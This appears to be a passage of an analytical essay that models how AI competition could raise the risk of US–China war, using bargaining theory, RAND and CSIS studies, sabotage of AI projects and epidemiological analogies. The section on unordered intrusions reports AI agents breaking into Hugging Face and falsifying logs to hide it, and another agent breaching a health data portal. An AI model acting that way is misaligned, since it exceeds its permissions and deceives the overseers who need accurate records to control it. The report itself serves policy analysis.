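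If AI made the nuclear balance less stable, for example by helping one side find the other's submarines, Trager's result suggests there would be fewer disputes. War could still become more likely. If disputes became a tenth as common but each was twenty times as likely to become a war, M would be 2. Kempkey and colleagues note that earlier research favours estimating how often disputes become wars for particular pairs or groups of countries, not for all states together, and the nuclear case is a good reason to do so.

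### The range of M

The arms-race studies support an M of roughly 1 to 3. The upper end is Sample's ratio without adjusting for confounding. Her ratio falls to about 2 when measured against a baseline that already includes arms races, and adjusting for confounding could reduce it to 1. An M of 5 is near the edge of the statistical uncertainty. An M of 10 or more would require Wallace's coding, a risk that adds to the baseline instead of multiplying it, or a large rise in the number of disputes.

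There is little evidence for an M below 1, though it is possible if arming deters challenges. All four comparisons in the arms-race table have ratios above 1, and Miller observes that Wallace's critics mostly showed he had exaggerated the danger, without showing that arms races prevent war.

This range is a reasonable starting point for a forecaster who expects AI to work like earlier military technologies. It is much weaker evidence about AI that could automate most research, because no past arms race offered either side anything similar. The measurements may not apply to AI either, since Wallace tracked military spending, whereas private companies pay for much of AI development. Miller also doubts that a modern arms race would show up in simple counts of money, troops or ships.

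A forecaster can weight both possibilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI resembles past arms races, with a multiplier of 2, and a 20% chance that it is far more disruptive, with a multiplier of 10. On a baseline of 1% a year, the chance of war over ten years is 27%. Nearly half of that comes from the disruptive case, where the historical ratios provide almost no guidance.

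## What theory and simulations say about the multiplier

Theories of why states fight may apply even to AI that has no close precedent. The most influential, the bargaining model of war, implies that the multiplier M may not be constant, because AI could have almost no effect on the chance of war up to some threshold and a very large effect beyond it.

### The bargaining model

War is wasteful, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fail is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to a deal it will later be able to break. Robert Powell built on this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

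The simplest version has two periods, now and later. A declining state D and a rising state R dispute something with a total value of 1, such as influence over the western Pacific. A war in either period gives all of it to the winner.

- p₁ is D's chance of winning a war now, and p₂ is its chance of winning one later, which is lower.
- c_D and c_R are the costs of a war to D and R, as shares of the value in dispute.

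Fighting now gives D an average of p₁ − c_D. If D waits, R may promise it a generous share, but R will keep the promise only if that beats fighting. A later war would give R (1 − p₂) − c_R, so the most that D can count on is the remainder, p₂ + c_R. D therefore prefers war now if:

p₁ − c_D > p₂ + c_R

Rearranging gives:

p₁ − p₂ > c_D + c_R

The left side is the power D expects to lose. The right side is the combined cost of war, which is what peace saves.

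Suppose D has a 60% chance of winning a war now, and war would reduce D's payoff by 0.25 and R's by 0.15. Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 to D, and the threshold is a power shift of 0.4.

| Future | p₂ | Power shift | Most D can expect from peace | D's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 | Peace |
| AI helps R somewhat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Peace |
| AI helps R greatly | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | War |

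If AI triples the power shift from 0.1 to 0.3, D's decision does not change, so M is 1. A further increase to 0.5 makes D attack.

Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, and this uncertainty smooths the jump. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 0.4, with about two-thirds of the weight between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose also that leaders who face a shift above the threshold have a 50% chance of attacking within ten years, and that the baseline hazard from everything else is 1% a year. The last column of the table gives the M that would produce the same ten-year risk.

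| Power shift | Chance it exceeds the threshold | Chance of war in ten years | Equivalent M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 17% | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 32% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 48% | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 54% | 7.7 |

Increasing the shift from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about one percentage point to the risk of war, while increasing it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 15. Two forecasters who disagree only slightly about how much AI will shift power could therefore reach very different values of M.

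M also depends on the baseline, because the preventive attack adds the same amount of risk whatever the baseline is, instead of multiplying the existing risk. With a shift of 0.4, the equivalent M is 6.8 on a baseline of 0.5% a year, 3.9 on 1% and 2.4 on 2%.

Slow change is safer than in the simple model because R has time to make concessions. If R can hand over something worth g now and cannot take it back later, the threshold rises to c_D + c_R + g. If g were 0.15, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.55, enough to prevent the war in the first table. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could let countries make binding commitments, which might also help by allowing R to promise more. Cheap autonomous weapons could instead raise the risk of war. If they halved the cost of war to both sides, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and a shift of 0.3 would no longer be safe.

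Another reason for war in Fearon's article is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose D puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and R puts its own at 0.7. These add up to 1.3, which is 0.3 more than 1. A settlement is still possible because their combined losses from war would be 0.4, which is larger than this excess. If R put its chance at 0.85, the excess would be 0.45 and no settlement would satisfy both.

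AI could make such disagreements more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

The closest study of the commitment problem for AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. It examines whether the prospect of AGI could tempt a state to attack a rival before the balance of power changes.

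Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's four variables: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The last includes the possibility that the rival would make excessive demands once stronger.

The bargaining model already contains the shift and the cost. A rough way to add the other two is to multiply the shift by e, the chance that an attack would prevent it, and by i, the chance that the rival would exploit its new strength. With a shift of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, D attacks if e and i are both 1. If one falls to 0.7 and the other stays at 1, the expected loss that an attack would prevent is 0.35, which is below the threshold, so D waits.

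This is why the researchers recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, as an alternative to an all-out race. Such measures lower e without slowing AI down.

According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first country's lead will last. Clark concludes that the risk depends largely on whether leaders take AGI seriously. Advisers who tell a government how powerful AI may become could help it prepare, but could also make an attack seem worthwhile.

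Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the absolute probability of preventive war is low. They found that states are more likely to go to war to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If the United States developed AGI first, an American attack to stop China from catching up would therefore be more likely than a Chinese attack to stop the United States from developing it.

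The model can explain this result. Suppose AGI gives the leader an 80% chance of winning a war now, but this will fall to 50% when its rival catches up. Suppose AGI also reduces the total cost of war to 0.25. The drop of 0.3 in the leader's chance of winning exceeds that cost, so it attacks. A country without AGI that expects its chance to fall from 50% to 20% faces the same drop, but its cost of war is 0.4, so it waits. The leader also knows that AGI works, whereas a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a prediction. The United States faced a similar choice when it considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

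A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still describes the probability of war as low, but its comparison is about preventive "attacks" rather than preventive "war". Such an attack might kill nobody, so a forecaster would also need to estimate the chance that it leads to a war.

Even a low absolute probability of war due to AI can put M well above 1 if the baseline is low. If AI added a 3% chance of preventive war over ten years, M would be 1.3 on a baseline of 1% a year and about 3.3 on a baseline of 0.13% a year, the lowest from past wars.

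The perceived shift may differ between Washington and Beijing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers whether China would expect American superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to leave it powerless. It mainly argues that China will watch American AI closely and can probably learn what happens inside American projects, so China's beliefs should be fairly accurate. However, more of the influential people in China seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That doubt keeps the perceived shift small for now, but the shift could grow suddenly if a breakthrough changed their minds.

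Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, the loser has a strong motive to attack. In the model, the large power shift that makes the race worth winning also pushes the loser past the threshold. Someone who argues for racing because the advantage would be enormous cannot consistently assume an M near 1.

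### Whether faster development would be safer

In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether speed adds to the danger. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do or how they will react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

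Kreps expects AGI itself to help in a crisis. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions might backfire. If both sides' systems gave similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other. In the bargaining model, this would reduce disagreement about who would win and so lower M.

Her argument requires transparency as well as speed. She assumes that governments can observe how AI systems score on tests and how much computing power goes into training them, even if the details stay secret. She admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not. She also admits that China might prefer secrecy, and that shared systems could reinforce leaders' mistakes if governments trusted the systems too much.

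Faster AI development could reduce the total risk of war by shortening the dangerous, ambiguous period before AGI. Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If the ambiguous period lasts 20 years, with a baseline of 1% a year and M = 3, the chance of war over those years is 45%. If faster development cut the ambiguous period to five years and AGI then lowered M to 0.5, the chance over the same 20 years would be 20%.

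But speed could also raise M during those five years, because it leaves less time for concessions and makes the power shift more sudden. The fast path would still be safer over the 20 years unless M rose above 10.5. If AGI had no calming effect, so that M returned to 1, the limit would be 9. The case for speed is therefore reasonable if the period after AGI is calm, but it fails if AGI leaves one country far ahead and its rival is still deciding whether to attack.

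Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the speed of AI development is itself dangerous and makes international crises likely. He expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he argues that competition is already causing companies to cut corners on safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing also tends to increase secrecy. If so, faster development would remove the transparency that Kreps's argument depends on.

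The collection's editors identify this as the main point in dispute, and it seems to favour Brundage. Companies and governments can speed up AI on their own, but transparency between rivals requires each to accept some risk that the other will cheat. Kreps makes a good case for more disclosure, but a weaker one for lowering M on the grounds that AI is advancing quickly.

Warnings about AI and war outnumber arguments that AI could help prevent war, but this is weak evidence about the multiplier M. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, observes that most writing on the subject focuses on risks and ethics and pays less attention to how AI could help states bargain.

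### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon's essay in the 2025 collection gives a reason to doubt very high values of M. He argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. To do that, it would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks neither is likely.

A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. For example, if the strike involved 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be 37%. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or moving weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the attacker, since the defender could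 smuggle small nuclear devices across the border, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

The bargaining model shows how strong this protection could be. Suppose each side thinks a war has a 5% chance of turning nuclear and values the nuclear damage at ten times whatever is in dispute. That adds 0.5 to each side's expected losses and raises the combined total from 0.4 to 1.4. The chance of winning cannot shift by more than 1, so no advance in AI could make a preventive war worthwhile.

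The result changes if leaders think national survival is at stake, because they might then regard nuclear damage as no worse than defeat. The same 5% chance would add only 0.05 for each side, and the threshold would be 0.5, which a large enough advance in AI could cross. Deterrence therefore depends partly on what leaders believe a rival would do with superintelligence.

Taiwan is also a harder case for Fearon's argument than an invasion of either country's homeland. He accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear rival, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The risk of nuclear war would still restrain both sides, but which side backed down would depend heavily on how much each cared about the island.

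Fearon gives two reasons to think AI could lower the risk of conventional war. Better surveillance and targeting should favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when crossing open ground. And if both sides could penetrate each other's military networks, neither could be sure that a complex attack would work, which he calls "a mild force for peace". He says these are guesses. The rest of his argument limits M but does not put it below 1, because the baseline already includes nuclear deterrence.

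Rendall and colleagues share some of his doubts about preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and attacks on a rival's AI programme might fail. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a country might take a similar risk if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

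The researchers reply to Fearon that fear of a first strike can be dangerous even if such a strike is impossible. A government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might fire first in a crisis. A weaker country might also hand launch decisions to AI, and the researchers cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them. They add that Taiwan supplies much of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

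Fearon accepts that fear of a first strike could make an intense crisis more dangerous, so the two sides partly agree. They disagree mostly about how often leaders will hold mistaken beliefs about AI, which theory cannot settle. The best-supported reason for an M above 1 is that AI would make a US–China crisis harder to control, and a multiplier suits that kind of effect.

### War games

A war game puts people or computer programs in the position of governments and records what they decide. Games can reveal pressures that a simple model leaves out, but they do not measure how often wars happen.

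In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played the American government and an AI agent played the Chinese one. The designers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set in the summer of 2027 and began with a Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to mobilise. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets, including ports, railways and airports.

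The game starts after the crisis has begun, so it cannot show whether AI makes such crises more common. Because of the token rule, its results are about where each side attacks and defends. They could help the United States protect its railways, but they do not show how often war would occur.

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises test how the American government might respond to advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of them built around a scenario called "Two Moonshots". A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor presents a crisis that also signals larger changes to come, and the participants work out what it means for the United States. Such an exercise can expose gaps in the government's plans, but the designers choose both the crisis and the AI capabilities, so neither is a finding of the exercise.

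The share of games in which players go to war differs from the real chance of war. Designers choose dangerous situations because calm ones teach little, and players know that nobody will die. As in the formula from Kempkey and colleagues, the hazard also depends on how often crises occur. With war in 40% of games, the implied hazard would be 0.8% a year if a crisis as serious as the one in the game happened once every 50 years, and 4% a year if it happened once every ten years.

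Wargames could come closer to measuring M if organisers ran the same crisis many times, added advanced AI to a randomly chosen half of the games, and compared how often each half ended in war. If players' excessive willingness to fight inflated both war rates by the same factor, the error would cancel out in the ratio.

The sample would have to be large. If war broke out in 8 of 20 games with AI and 4 of 20 without it, the ratio would be 2, but the 90% interval would run from about 0.8 to 4.7. Like the arms-race ratios, this one would leave out any change in the number of crises.

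Game theory does not supply a rate of war either. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, works out which strategies two players would choose, given what each gains or loses from every outcome. In this model, growing shared risks, such as misuse of AI or its spread to other countries, could create conditions for cooperation. The model can help identify what might change a government's incentives, but the gains and losses are assumptions, and it finds the players' best strategies rather than how often real governments would go to war.

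### From conditions to a multiplier

Neither the theorists nor the designers of these games appear to have published a value for M. Their work is most useful for identifying the conditions under which M would be large. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones hold, then multiply these probabilities to get the chance of preventive war.

| Condition within ten years | Sceptical forecaster | Worried forecaster |
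|---|---|---|
| Leaders expect AI to give a rival a decisive advantage | 30% | 60% |
| They expect the change to be fast and lasting | 50% | 70% |
| They think an attack would stop it | 50% | 70% |
| They accept the risk of nuclear war and attack | 20% | 50% |
| All four | 1.5% | 15% |

The percentages are invented. On a baseline of 1% a year, and assuming every such attack leads to war, the sceptic's figures raise the ten-year risk from 9.5% to 11%, an M of about 1.15, and the worried forecaster's figures raise it to 23%, an M of about 2.6. Their answers to any one question differ by no more than a factor of 2.5, but combined, these differences make the worried forecaster's estimate of the chance of preventive war ten times the sceptic's.

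## When AI opens new routes to war

The sceptical and worried forecasters each add a risk of preventive attack to the baseline, and only then work out which M would give the same total. They have to work in that order, because no multiplier can produce a risk that is zero without AI. AI can also make existing routes to war more dangerous, and a forecaster can allow for both effects by writing:

hazard with AI = m × B + n

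B is the baseline hazard, m is the factor by which AI scales the existing routes to war, and n is the new term, the yearly hazard from routes that exist only because of AI. Dividing by B gives the apparent multiplier, the M that someone would find by comparing the total with the baseline:

M = m + n / B

### A settlement over Taiwan

Suppose the baseline is 1% a year, AI leaves the risk from existing routes unchanged (m = 1), and the new term is also 1%. The total is 2% a year, so M appears to be 2. Someone who thinks AI doubles the risk from every existing route and opens no new ones also gets 2%.

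The two views give different forecasts if the baseline changes. Suppose a settlement over Taiwan halves the baseline to 0.5% a year. The multiplier gives 2 × 0.5%, or 1.0% a year. The sum gives 0.5% + 1%, or 1.5% a year, because the settlement doesn't reduce the risk of war from attacks on AI projects. The chance of war within ten years falls from 18% to 9.6% under the multiplier, but only to 14% under the sum.

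Either the Taiwan dispute or the AI dispute could ease without the other. Trump and Xi discussed Taiwan and AI safety as separate matters when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

As in the bargaining model, the apparent multiplier depends on the baseline. The sceptic's 1.5% chance of preventive war over ten years is a hazard of about 0.15% a year, and the worried forecaster's 15% is about 1.6% a year. The table shows each hazard added to the baselines from past wars, with m = 1.

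| Baseline hazard per year | Apparent M, sceptic | Apparent M, worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (one-sixth of Clare's rate) | 2.2 | 13.5 |
| 0.4% (half of Clare's rate) | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.65% (direct count without Korea) | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.95% (direct count with Korea) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2.8% (Allison's rate over 50 years) | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The worried forecaster holds the same beliefs about AI in every row, yet the apparent M ranges from 1.6 to 13.5. A published M of 13.5 might therefore reflect a low baseline more than an alarming view of AI.

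For two states that almost never fight, even a large multiplier adds almost no risk from AI. With a baseline of 0.001% a year, an M of 10 raises the risk of war to 0.01% a year, or about 0.1% over ten years. That may be right for close allies, who could ask to inspect each other's AI projects. It is less plausible for two countries that are at peace only because they are far apart and have little to fight about. A dangerous AI project could give them something to fight about, and cyberattacks and long-range missiles don't require a shared border.

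### Force against an AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known description of such a route. It argues that a state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival whether the bid succeeded or failed. If the rival kept control of the AI, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, every country would be in danger. States would therefore sabotage such a project or threaten to. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

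They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

- espionage against the project and its staff
- covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
- physical strikes on the same targets
- broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as a vulnerability alongside nuclear deterrence, which fits an added term better than a multiplier. But they do not present it as a likely cause of war. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter attempts to monopolise superintelligence, and think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. If they are right, n is small, and m could even fall because neither side would fear a sudden shift in power. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe the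 targets as projects that a state sees as imminent threats to its survival, which would exclude most AI development.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, doubts the threats would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and leaders would have no obvious threshold for attacking. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so leaders would face no single moment when they had to decide. He also thinks neither government currently sees the contest as a race to a sudden finish.

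These are good reasons to expect a small n in most years. They apply less to covert sabotage, which needs an insider or a software flaw instead of hundreds of missiles. Mazarr also thinks a policy of threatening attacks would itself be dangerous. Each government would watch the other's AI work for signs of a breakthrough, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Sabotage short of war has happened before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. None of the three is a good guide to how China or the United States would react to sabotage by the other, because the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States.

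The size of n depends on which kind of attack a government chooses. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one side attacks the other's AI project. Nine in ten attacks are covert and have a 1% chance of starting a war, and the rest are missile strikes with a 30% chance. The new term is:

n = 5% × (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%) = 0.2% a year

Missile strikes account for about three-quarters of that risk even though they are only a tenth of the attacks.

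Better protection for AI projects could therefore raise the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. In the example, if missile strikes were the only remaining option, n would fall only if the chance of an attack dropped from 5% a year to below 0.65%, so protection would have to discourage about 87% of attackers. Stronger cybersecurity alone might not achieve this, but the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend might if it also protected against missiles, for instance by dispersing the data centres.

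### Intrusions that nobody ordered

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into a foreign country's systems without anyone telling them to. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American broadcaster Voice of America, describes two recent intrusions. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the intrusion. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

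These cases show that agents can break into outside systems without permission. We can infer little from them about the risk of war, because neither involved one rival's agents breaking into the other's systems. A government might react very differently if a rival's agent shut down part of its power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace, which could make escalation between great powers more likely.

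An invented example breaks this risk into steps. Suppose agents from one country break into systems in the other 100 times a year.

| Step | Assumption | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | | 100 |
| Intrusions that damage a critical system | 1 in 500 | 0.2 |
| Damage that officials mistake for a deliberate attack, causing a military crisis | 1 in 10 | 0.02 |
| Crises that become wars | 1 in 20 | 0.001 |

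The new term, n, is 0.1% a year, which raises a 1% baseline by a tenth. But the number of intrusions could grow quickly as companies deploy more agents. Ten times as many intrusions would raise n to 1% a year and the apparent M to 2, even if relations between the two governments stayed the same.

The last two steps are the hardest to estimate. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said there are still no concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

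### The US–China incident channel

The two governments have begun to address this risk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

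Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. The two governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

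The channel was still a plan in November. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim of the talks was to set it up, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

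The two measures would reduce different parts of the hazard. The channel could lower n by helping officials find out that an intrusion was an accident. Human control of military decisions would mostly lower m, by giving leaders a better chance to stop a crisis over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

Suppose the baseline is 1% a year, m is 1.5, and n is 0.5% and comes entirely from accidental intrusions. The total is then 1% × 1.5 + 0.5%, or 2% a year. A channel that halved n would reduce the total to 1.75%, and so would a rule on human control that lowered m to 1.25. If a Taiwan settlement then halved the baseline, the channel would still prevent 0.25 percentage points of risk a year, but the rule would prevent only 0.125.

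The channel would help less with deliberate sabotage, since a government that had secretly damaged a rival's AI project would not report it. It might even use the channel to claim the damage was an accident. If officials suspected this, they would also trust honest reports less.

### Several routes at once

The existing routes to war can have different factors too. If s₁, s₂ and so on are each route's share of the baseline, the overall factor is the weighted average:

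m = s₁ × m₁ + s₂ × m₂ + ...

The table uses invented numbers to compare two forecasters. Both start from a baseline of 1% a year and think AI raises it to 2%. One thinks the main danger is a faster Taiwan crisis, and the other worries more about attacks on AI projects.

| Route | Baseline | Taiwan-focused forecaster | Sabotage-focused forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.7% | × 2.4 = 1.68% | × 1.2 = 0.84% |
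| Clashes at sea or in the air elsewhere | 0.2% | × 1.1 = 0.22% | × 2 = 0.40% |
| Korea | 0.1% | × 1 = 0.10% | × 1 = 0.10% |
| Routes that exist only because of AI | 0 | 0 | 0.66% |
| Total | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If both forecasters published only "M = 2", readers would miss their disagreement about how much different policies would reduce the risk of war. Halving the risk over Taiwan would lower the annual risk of war by 0.84 percentage points in the Taiwan-focused forecast and 0.42 in the sabotage-focused one. Halving the risk from the new routes would lower it by 0.33 points in the sabotage-focused forecast and not at all in the Taiwan-focused one.

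A route with a large AI factor can still matter less than others. The sabotage-focused forecaster thinks AI doubles the risk of clashes elsewhere, but that risk is so low without AI that doubling it adds only 0.2 percentage points. Taiwan remains this forecaster's largest single source of risk, at 0.84%, although AI barely changes that figure. Each route's total risk matters most for preventing war, whatever its cause, while the increase due to AI is more useful for deciding whether to slow AI down.

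### Asbestos, smoking and war

Epidemiologists face the same choice between multiplying and adding when two causes of a disease act together. In a classic study of asbestos and smoking, Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979) compared yearly lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men between American insulation workers and men who had not worked with asbestos.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11 | 58 |
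| Smokers | 123 | 602 |

Among non-smokers, the effect of asbestos can be described as multiplying the death rate by about 5 or as adding 47 deaths, and both descriptions fit the data perfectly. They lead to different predictions for smokers, whose baseline is 123 deaths. Adding 47 gives 170 deaths, while multiplying by the exact ratio gives about 634. The actual figure is 602, which is much closer to the result of multiplying.

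A forecaster of US–China war has only one row of this table. Even if the forecaster knew that the hazard was exactly 1% without AI competition and 2% with it, they could not tell whether AI doubles the risk or adds one percentage point. Sample's arms-race data left the same question open.

Evidence from other pairs of states could help show whether AI multiplies the baseline risk of war or adds to it, but it would accumulate slowly. Suppose ten pairs of countries with advanced AI each have a baseline risk of 0.1% a year. If AI doubles that risk, the chance that none of the pairs goes to war in ten years is 82%. If AI instead adds one percentage point a year to each pair's risk, the chance is 33%. A peaceful decade would therefore be only 2.5 times as likely under doubling as under addition, and even this comparison assumes that AI would add the same risk to every pair.

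Statisticians have standard models for both forms. In the proportional hazards model, which David Cox introduced in 1972, each cause multiplies the hazard. In the alternative that Odd Aalen proposed in 1980, each cause adds its own amount, which can change over time. Aalen's model suits attacks on AI projects, which may be a serious danger for only a few years. But estimating either model takes many observed events, so a forecaster can borrow the equation but still has to guess the numbers.

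The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that public health officials should judge combined causes by addition, because they need to know how many cases they can prevent. If smokers had the same death rate as the non-smokers in their group, there would be 544 fewer deaths per 100,000 among the insulation workers and 112 fewer among the other men. Likewise, the Taiwan settlement lowers the yearly risk by one percentage point if AI multiplies the baseline and by half a point if AI adds to it.

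Rothman also described each case of a disease as the result of several causes that are sufficient only in combination. The same idea applies to a war that begins with an AI intrusion. If officials would mistake the intrusion for an attack only during a crisis over Taiwan, the war would require both the intrusion and the crisis, so settling the dispute over Taiwan would prevent it.

A new route can therefore depend partly on old quarrels. If half of the 1% new term needs a Taiwan crisis, the settlement cuts that half from 0.5% to 0.25%. The total becomes 0.5% + 0.25% + 0.5%, or 1.25% a year, midway between the predictions of the multiplier and the sum. More generally, if a share s of the new term rises and falls with the baseline, the hazard after the settlement is:

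1.5% − s × 0.5%

Forecasters could make progress by debating the value of s. Governments might consider a physical strike on a data centre only if they already expect to fight, which suggests a high s. But a government could fear that even a friendly country will lose control of its AI, which suggests a lower s.

### Writing every risk as a ratio

A single multiplier can accurately summarize one forecast for one pair of states over one period, because any risk equals the baseline times some ratio. If the hazard is 1% without AI and 2% with it, M = 2 whatever caused the increase.

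The ratio misleads when someone reuses it with a different baseline. Suppose a reader accepts a new term of 1% a year but prefers a baseline of 0.4%. Multiplying by 2 gives 0.8% a year, while adding gives 1.4%. With a baseline of 1.95%, multiplying gives 3.9% and adding gives about 3%. Reusing the ratio therefore understates the danger from AI for people with a lower baseline and overstates it for people with a higher one.

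Applying M to a different period from the one it was estimated for causes a similar error. If attacks on AI projects add 2 percentage points a year to a 1% annual baseline, but only in the last five years of a decade, the ten-year M is about 2. The true ratio is 1 for the first five years and 3 for the last five.

Policy can also change the ratio. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. If that commitment halved the new term n from 1% to 0.5%, the apparent M would fall from 2 to 1.5. A forecaster would have to estimate n to recalculate the ratio after each such change, so publishing n from the start is simpler.

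### Counting the same war twice

Adding terms can also overstate the risk, because the routes may overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues include chip factories among the possible targets of covert sabotage, and many of the most advanced ones are in Taiwan. A war that began with an attack on such a factory could be counted twice, as a war over Taiwan and as a war that began with an attack on an AI project.

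If the baseline is 1%, m is 1.5 and n is 1%, the total is 2.5% a year. But if 0.3 points of n are wars the forecaster has also included in the higher Taiwan risk, the correct total is 2.2%. Kempkey and colleagues, who expect AI mostly to intensify existing routes, warn that separate pathways with a common cause can lead to this kind of double counting. They add that treating pathways as independent can also understate the risk, because some reinforce each other.

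The boundary between old and new routes depends partly on how the forecaster describes them. "An attack on an AI project" has a baseline of zero, but "an attack to stop a rival from growing stronger" has a higher one, because some of the wars behind Clare's 2% began that way. As a practical test, the forecaster can ask whether the danger would remain if the two countries settled their other disputes. It belongs in n if it would remain, and in m if it would shrink along with those disputes.

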